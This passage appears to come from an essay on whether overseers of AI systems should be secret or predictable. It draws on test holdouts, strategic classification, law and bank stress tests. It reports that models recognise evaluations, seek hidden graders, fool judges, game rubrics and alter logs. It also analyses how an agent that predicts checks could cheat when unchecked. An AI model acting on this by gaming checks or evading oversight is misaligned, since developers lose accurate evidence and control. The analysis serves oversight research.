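where *τ* is the error that users will tolerate. With 10,000 items and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about 100 questions without noise and 10,000 with it. With 100 items, both formulas give about one, so noise offers little protection to a small test.

*The reusable holdout* describes a way to keep hidden data useful for longer by answering from them only when necessary. An analyst first measures a result on their own data. If the hidden data give nearly the same result, the program repeats the analyst's figure, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden data. If the results differ, the program returns a noisy figure from the hidden data, which it can do only a fixed number of times. As long as that limit isn't reached, the number of questions the analyst can ask grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set.

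In one demonstration, the data had 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so no method could predict better than 50%. The analyst chose 500 attributes that seemed to match the labels in both the analyst's data and the hidden data. Measured accuracy was then about 63% on an ordinary hidden set and about 50% on the reusable one. The analyst wasn't trying to cheat, but using the hidden set to help choose attributes was enough to inflate the ordinary set's accuracy estimate.

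If an overseer adds noise to its verdicts, it also has to limit repeated queries, or a user could ask the same question many times and average the answers. Noise also makes individual verdicts less accurate, which may not matter for ranking models but matters a great deal when an agent is waiting for permission to run a command.

### Hidden judges and tests for AI

A gold judge is a hidden overseer, since the model never receives its verdicts as rewards. But developers see those verdicts, and if they keep the version of the model with the highest gold score, or change the training whenever that score falls, the gold judge's errors start to influence the result. Each peak gold score in the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, for example, was the highest of about 30 gradings, so luck probably raised it a little. A developer could reduce this effect by consulting one gold judge during development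 and keeping another for a single final check, as Kaggle does with its test data.

Even a completely hidden judge can make the same errors as the judge used in training. This is how the Llama model in Liu and colleagues' experiment fooled a gold judge it had never trained against.

A test may also reveal who is running it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given a random transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as the more test-like one 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. In the 2026 studies described earlier, some models tried to find the grading program or extract information about hidden tests.

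Secrecy can still help by making a model's predictions less accurate, since the model may guess wrongly about who is judging it. For example, o3 used the name "Redwood" for nearly any tester. By the formula given earlier, if an overseer wrongly passes 5% of bad work, lowering the accuracy of a model's predictions from 95% to 80% cuts its success rate from 50% to 17%, which is still more than three times the overseer's ordinary error rate. No published study has measured how much hiding a judge's identity or rubric reduces that accuracy.

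### Hidden from whom?

An evaluator can be kept secret from the system it judges and still be open to an outside auditor. A model in training doesn't need to see its judge's instructions, but the auditor could read them, run the judge on new examples, look for mistakes, and check whether its verdicts match the criteria.

Publishing the criteria is riskier than showing them to an auditor, because developers train models on text from the internet, and a public rubric may end up in a later model's training data. Evaluators can avoid this by publishing each test only after they retire it. To prove that they didn't alter the test in the meantime, they can publish a cryptographic *hash* of it at the start. This is a short code computed from the test file that would almost certainly change if anyone edited the file, but doesn't reveal its contents.

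Anyone who knows a secret might leak it, including auditors. If 20 people each have an independent 2% chance of leaking a test in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 33%. The KPMG case suggests that leaks may be more likely, and less independent, when the company being evaluated is hiring. An evaluator can reduce the risk by giving each auditor only part of the test and by temporarily barring auditors from working for the companies the test covers.

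### What secrecy costs

When an overseer is secret, the people it judges can't easily contest its verdicts. If a hidden test's answer key contains an error, a developer whose model answered correctly sees only a lower score. The banks similarly complained in their lawsuit that regulators were setting costly requirements by a method nobody outside could examine. An appeals body with access to the hidden material could review disputed verdicts without making the material public. But it would have to explain its decisions, and each explanation would reveal something about the test.

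Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to correct the overseer's mistakes. The Federal Reserve expects academics and banks to help improve its models now that they can read them, and says that outsiders had already raised concerns about its loss rates for some kinds of asset. But banks have an interest in reporting only the errors that hurt them. Barr therefore fears that the models will grow more lenient over time, because the Federal Reserve will correct them where they are too harsh but not where they are too lenient. Independent reviewers would have less reason to be selective if someone paid them to look for both kinds of error.

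Insiders gain most from a secret because their competitors don't have it. The Federal Reserve tried to prevent this in its *Stress Testing Policy Statement* (2019) by promising to tell banks nothing about the test that it did not also tell the public. It reasoned that newly tested banks would then know as much as banks it had tested for years. But a bank with ten years of results can compare them with its loans and infer something about the Fed's models. Large French law firms can similarly learn about judges from their own cases, despite the ban on profiling. A developer that has submitted a hundred models to a private test can also learn something about how the test works. Limiting submissions narrows that advantage. Publishing old verdicts would share it with newcomers, but would also erode the test's secrecy faster.

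## When is a predictable overseer better than an unpredictable one?

People need to know how a court will apply a rule to avoid breaking it, so the foresight that helps Holmes's bad man also lets everyone else obey the law. Nobody could exploit a predictable overseer who never erred, so predictability is not in itself a weakness. These arguments therefore support making an overseer's standards predictable, but not its mistakes.

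### Rules that people can follow

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) lists the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's eight requirements for governing by rules: rules should be general, public, prospective, coherent, clear, stable and practicable, and officials should act in line with them. The economist Friedrich Hayek emphasised that people can plan their affairs when they can foresee how the state will use its power.

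H. L. A. Hart, Fuller's main opponent, agreed that rules must be intelligible, possible to obey and mostly not retrospective. In *Hart on Legality, Justice, and Morality*, Gardner (2010) explains that Hart thought law could not guide people at all without meeting these conditions. Hart also thought justice required them, because people should have a fair chance to obey before they face punishment. But he thought a legal system could meet the conditions and still be deeply unjust. Similarly, an overseer could apply a bad rubric with perfect consistency.

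Fuller also thought that judging people by unpublished rules shows indifference to their capacity to direct their own lives. That argument applies to the developers whose models an overseer tests, but less clearly to the models. The practical argument applies to both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that laws guide both citizens' conduct and officials' responses to disobedience. A secret law can still guide the officials. Similarly, a secret rubric can guide a judge model's grading, but not the behavior of the AI system being graded.

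A published standard also lets outsiders check the overseer. If a developer announces that its model will refuse a certain kind of request, anyone can send a hundred such requests and count the refusals. Without the announcement, they can still count the refusals but can't tell which responses were mistakes.

### Consistency in training

A model in training can learn from verdicts without reading the rubric, but inconsistent verdicts slow it down. Suppose an overseer flips 40% of its verdicts at random, so it passes 60% of good work and 40% of bad work. If one habit produces good work and another produces bad work, the model needs about 50 verdicts on each before the difference in pass rates clearly stands out from chance. If the overseer flips only 20%, about four verdicts on each are enough.

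When reviewers apply different standards, training can also reward a model for working out who is grading it, which is a form of metagaming. Suppose reviewer A approves 90% of short reports and 10% of long ones, reviewer B does the opposite, and a coin toss picks the reviewer. A model that can't tell them apart passes half the time whatever length it chooses, while one that can passes 90% of the time by writing short reports for A and long ones for B. If both reviewers applied the same standard in the same way, knowing which one was grading wouldn't help the model pass.

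A lottery among overseers is therefore safest when they agree about good work and differ only in which bad work they miss.

### Changing to fit a published rule

A published rule can also show people what to fake. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) describe a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well. If it selects pupils by the number of books at home, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

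*Strategic classification* is the study of decision rules that people respond to in this way. In Hardt and colleagues' model, one player publishes a rule, and the other changes their features, such as the number of books they own, if a favourable decision is worth more to them than the change costs. The first player wants decisions that fit the original features, so they must allow for these changes when choosing the rule.

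Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, a book costs €10, and every family values a place at €1,000. If the school requires 101 books, a family with 10 will buy another 91. If it requires 200, only families who already own more than 100 will find the extra books worth buying. The school then admits exactly the children it wanted, even though its rule is public.

The higher bar is expensive for the families it lets through, because a family with 120 books has to spend €800 on books it doesn't need. It also fails if some families value a place much more than others, because a family willing to pay €5,000 could start with no books and still get in.

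### When hiding the rule backfires

The school might hope to discourage book-buying further by keeping the 200-book bar secret. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when people have to guess the bar.

Suppose families think the bar is 180 books when it is 200. Those with 100 to 179 books buy enough to reach 180 and stop, while those with 180 to 199 buy nothing. The school wanted all of these children but rejects them. The guess was wrong only about homes with 180 to 199 books, but it affects far more families because those with fewer books stop buying at 180. If families guess 220 instead, only those with 100 to 119 books wrongly give up, though many others buy more than they need.

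Ghalme and colleagues define the *price of opacity* as the decision-maker's error rate when people must guess the rule, minus its error rate when they know it. They prove that this price is positive whenever wrong guesses change the verdicts of more than twice as many people as the published rule misjudges. If the published rule misjudges 5% of people and wrong guesses change the verdicts of 12%, at most 5 of those 12 percentage points can be corrections, and the other 7 or more are new errors.

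They also simulated applicants for 20,222 loans from Prosper, a website where people lend to one another. Each applicant tried to learn the lender's secret rule from examples. When applicants had few examples, secrecy raised the lender's error rate by about nine percentage points, and the rule wrongly rejected about half of the creditworthy applicants. Even with 4,096 examples each, the error rate was about four points higher than with an open rule. Secrecy did the most harm to people who had few contacts whose results they could learn from.

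The study counted applicants as creditworthy if Prosper's own system had given them a good grade, not if they later repaid a loan. The lender also used a rule designed for people who knew it, so the results are strongest as evidence against making a rule stricter and then hiding it. Ghalme and colleagues found an artificial case in which secrecy reduced errors, and showed that a lender who could anticipate applicants' guesses about the rule could take those guesses into account.

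An approval check for AI agents could fail in the same way if agents had to provide evidence that a command was safe but were never told what evidence would count.

### Gaming or improvement?

Buying unread books doesn't make a child a better pupil, but studying for a test might. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, therefore ask when a published rule leads people to improve instead of gaming it. In their main example, a student divides a fixed amount of time between three activities, and the teacher sees only the test and homework scores. An hour of each might add these points:

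| Activity | Test | Homework |
|---|---|---|
| Studying | 2 | 2 |
| Cheating on the test | 3 | 0 |
| Copying homework answers | 0 | 3 |

A student can raise the test score fastest by cheating and the homework score fastest by copying. But if each score counts for half the grade, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. Even a student who cares only about the grade will therefore study. The same is true if the test counts for between a third and two-thirds of the grade.

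Now suppose an hour of cheating adds 7 points to the test score instead of 3. With equal weights, cheating adds 3.5 points to the grade, so the student cheats. The teacher can make studying beat cheating by reducing the test's weight below two-sevenths, but then homework counts for so much that copying beats studying. No weighting gets the student to study, and Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no other rule that rewards higher scores would either. Instead of studying for an hour, the student could cheat for 17 minutes and copy for 40, get the same scores and have three minutes left. Combining cheating and copying saves time whenever cheating adds more than 6 points an hour.

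Hiding the weights could bring back cheating even in the original example. A student who wrongly guessed that the test counted for 80% would expect 2.4 points from an hour of cheating and only 2 from an hour of studying. Publishing a rule doesn't help much if people can't understand it. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this kind of model to people who find a rule too complex to follow.

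A better response to the 7-point cheat is to make cheating harder, or to add an oral exam that only studying helps with. Overseers of AI systems can similarly combine several measures, chosen so that good work improves all of them but each trick improves only one.

To choose such measures, the overseer has to know what causes what. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, imagine a company that hires programmers partly for their contributions to open-source software. If contributing makes people more skilled, applicants who contribute more to get the job also become better programmers. If skilled people just tend to contribute more, the extra work improves only the application. Contributions and skill are correlated in both cases, so the company can't tell from the correlation alone which case it faces. Miller and colleagues prove that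 designing rules that reliably produce improvement is as hard as discovering these causes.

A measure can encourage a quality without directly causing it. For example, a test score doesn't make anyone knowledgeable, but it gives students a reason to learn if learning is the easiest way to raise it.

### Which gaming should overseers resist?

Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, define gaming as deliberately changing an algorithm's estimate without changing the quality it estimates. This definition covers efforts to win deserved verdicts as well as undeserved ones. For example, a reliable borrower is gaming the algorithm if they start using credit cards only to build a record for lenders.

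They identify four values that gaming affects, but decline to rank them: people's control over how others judge them, the accuracy of decisions, fairness between groups, and the time and money both sides spend. In *The right to game AI-systems*, Van den Boom argues that gaming can be a legitimate way to contest automated decisions about insurance, health and welfare.

That defence depends on a person's stake in the decision, so it is hard to extend to a model in training. A model that games its grader leaves its developers with a worse product and misleading evidence about it. Bambauer and Zarsky distinguish gaming by changing one's conduct from gaming by falsifying the information an algorithm receives. An agent that pads its report is changing its conduct, while one that alters its log is falsifying information. Altering logs deserves more resistance because developers need accurate logs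 to discover the other kinds of gaming.

Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that people can game decision-making algorithms in only a narrow range of situations, even when the algorithms' owners disclose a lot about them. For example, a loan applicant can't quickly acquire a long credit history. But a language model writes every word of the answer its judge reads, so it may have much more room for gaming than a loan applicant does.

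### Known principles, uncertain checks

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are public documents that describe how the companies want their models to behave. A developer can publish such principles and still keep its models uncertain about which cases it will check, when and how. Similarly, US accounting firms are meant to know the auditing standards but not which of their audits inspectors will choose.

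The principles can guide a model only if the verdicts in training match them, as Fuller's last requirement implies. If the published document requires honesty but the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, training favours what the grader rewards. In Højmark and colleagues' experiments, the late version of o3 mostly followed the grader when the two conflicted.

The uncertainty also has to survive a model's attempts to work out the checks. In the inspection game described earlier, cheating gained an agent 1 if nobody checked and cost it 9 if somebody did, so checking just over 10% of cases was enough to deter it. Suppose the agent can now tell with accuracy *a* whether the overseer will check a case. It can behave well when it expects a check and cheat when it doesn't. To deter it in the cases that look safe, the overseer has to check a share of all cases greater than

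*a* / (*a* + 9(1 − *a*)).

| Agent's accuracy at recognising checks | Share of cases the overseer must check |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 10% |
| 80% | 31% |
| 95% | 68% |
| 99% | 92% |

These figures assume that every check catches cheating. Against an agent that recognises nearly all checks, the overseer has to check nearly everything.

Copying the agent's logs before choosing which cases to check, as suggested earlier, keeps the agent's accuracy at 50% if the overseer chooses at random. But it comes too late if the agent has already deleted a company's data. Artificial tests are also harder to disguise than samples of real work.

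Checking methods are probably the hardest part of oversight to keep unpredictable. An agent that knows what log reviewers usually miss can exploit that in every case, without knowing which cases they will review.

### Correcting errors or hiding them

Supporters of openness argue that overseers should respond to predictable errors by making fewer of them. Hardt and colleagues warn that rules leak and that outsiders can often learn them from past decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders. Defenders of secrecy, as Barr was for the bank stress tests, reply that some errors will always remain and that overseers shouldn't make them easy to find. Hardt and colleagues accept that secrecy may be necessary in some cases.

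The formula for selective submission implies that reducing the overseer's errors and making its verdicts harder to predict can be about equally effective. If an author predicts verdicts with 95% accuracy, cutting the overseer's error rate from 5% to 1% helps about as much as hiding enough information to reduce the author's accuracy to 80%.

Correcting an overseer's errors also helps when nobody is gaming it, and a correction stays effective as verdicts accumulate, while a secret becomes less effective as past verdicts reveal it. But an author who can find and repeat one remaining error will succeed every time, whether the overseer's error rate is 5% or 1%.

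Much therefore depends on whether honest testers find errors before anyone exploits them, and on how quickly the overseer can fix them. The case for openness is strong in arithmetic, where a program can confirm an error and developers can often correct it the same day. In research or legal advice, experts may disagree about whether a verdict was wrong, so more errors will stay uncorrected and there is more reason to hide them. An overseer of such work could still publish its standards and measured error rate, while withholding examples of errors it has not yet fixed.
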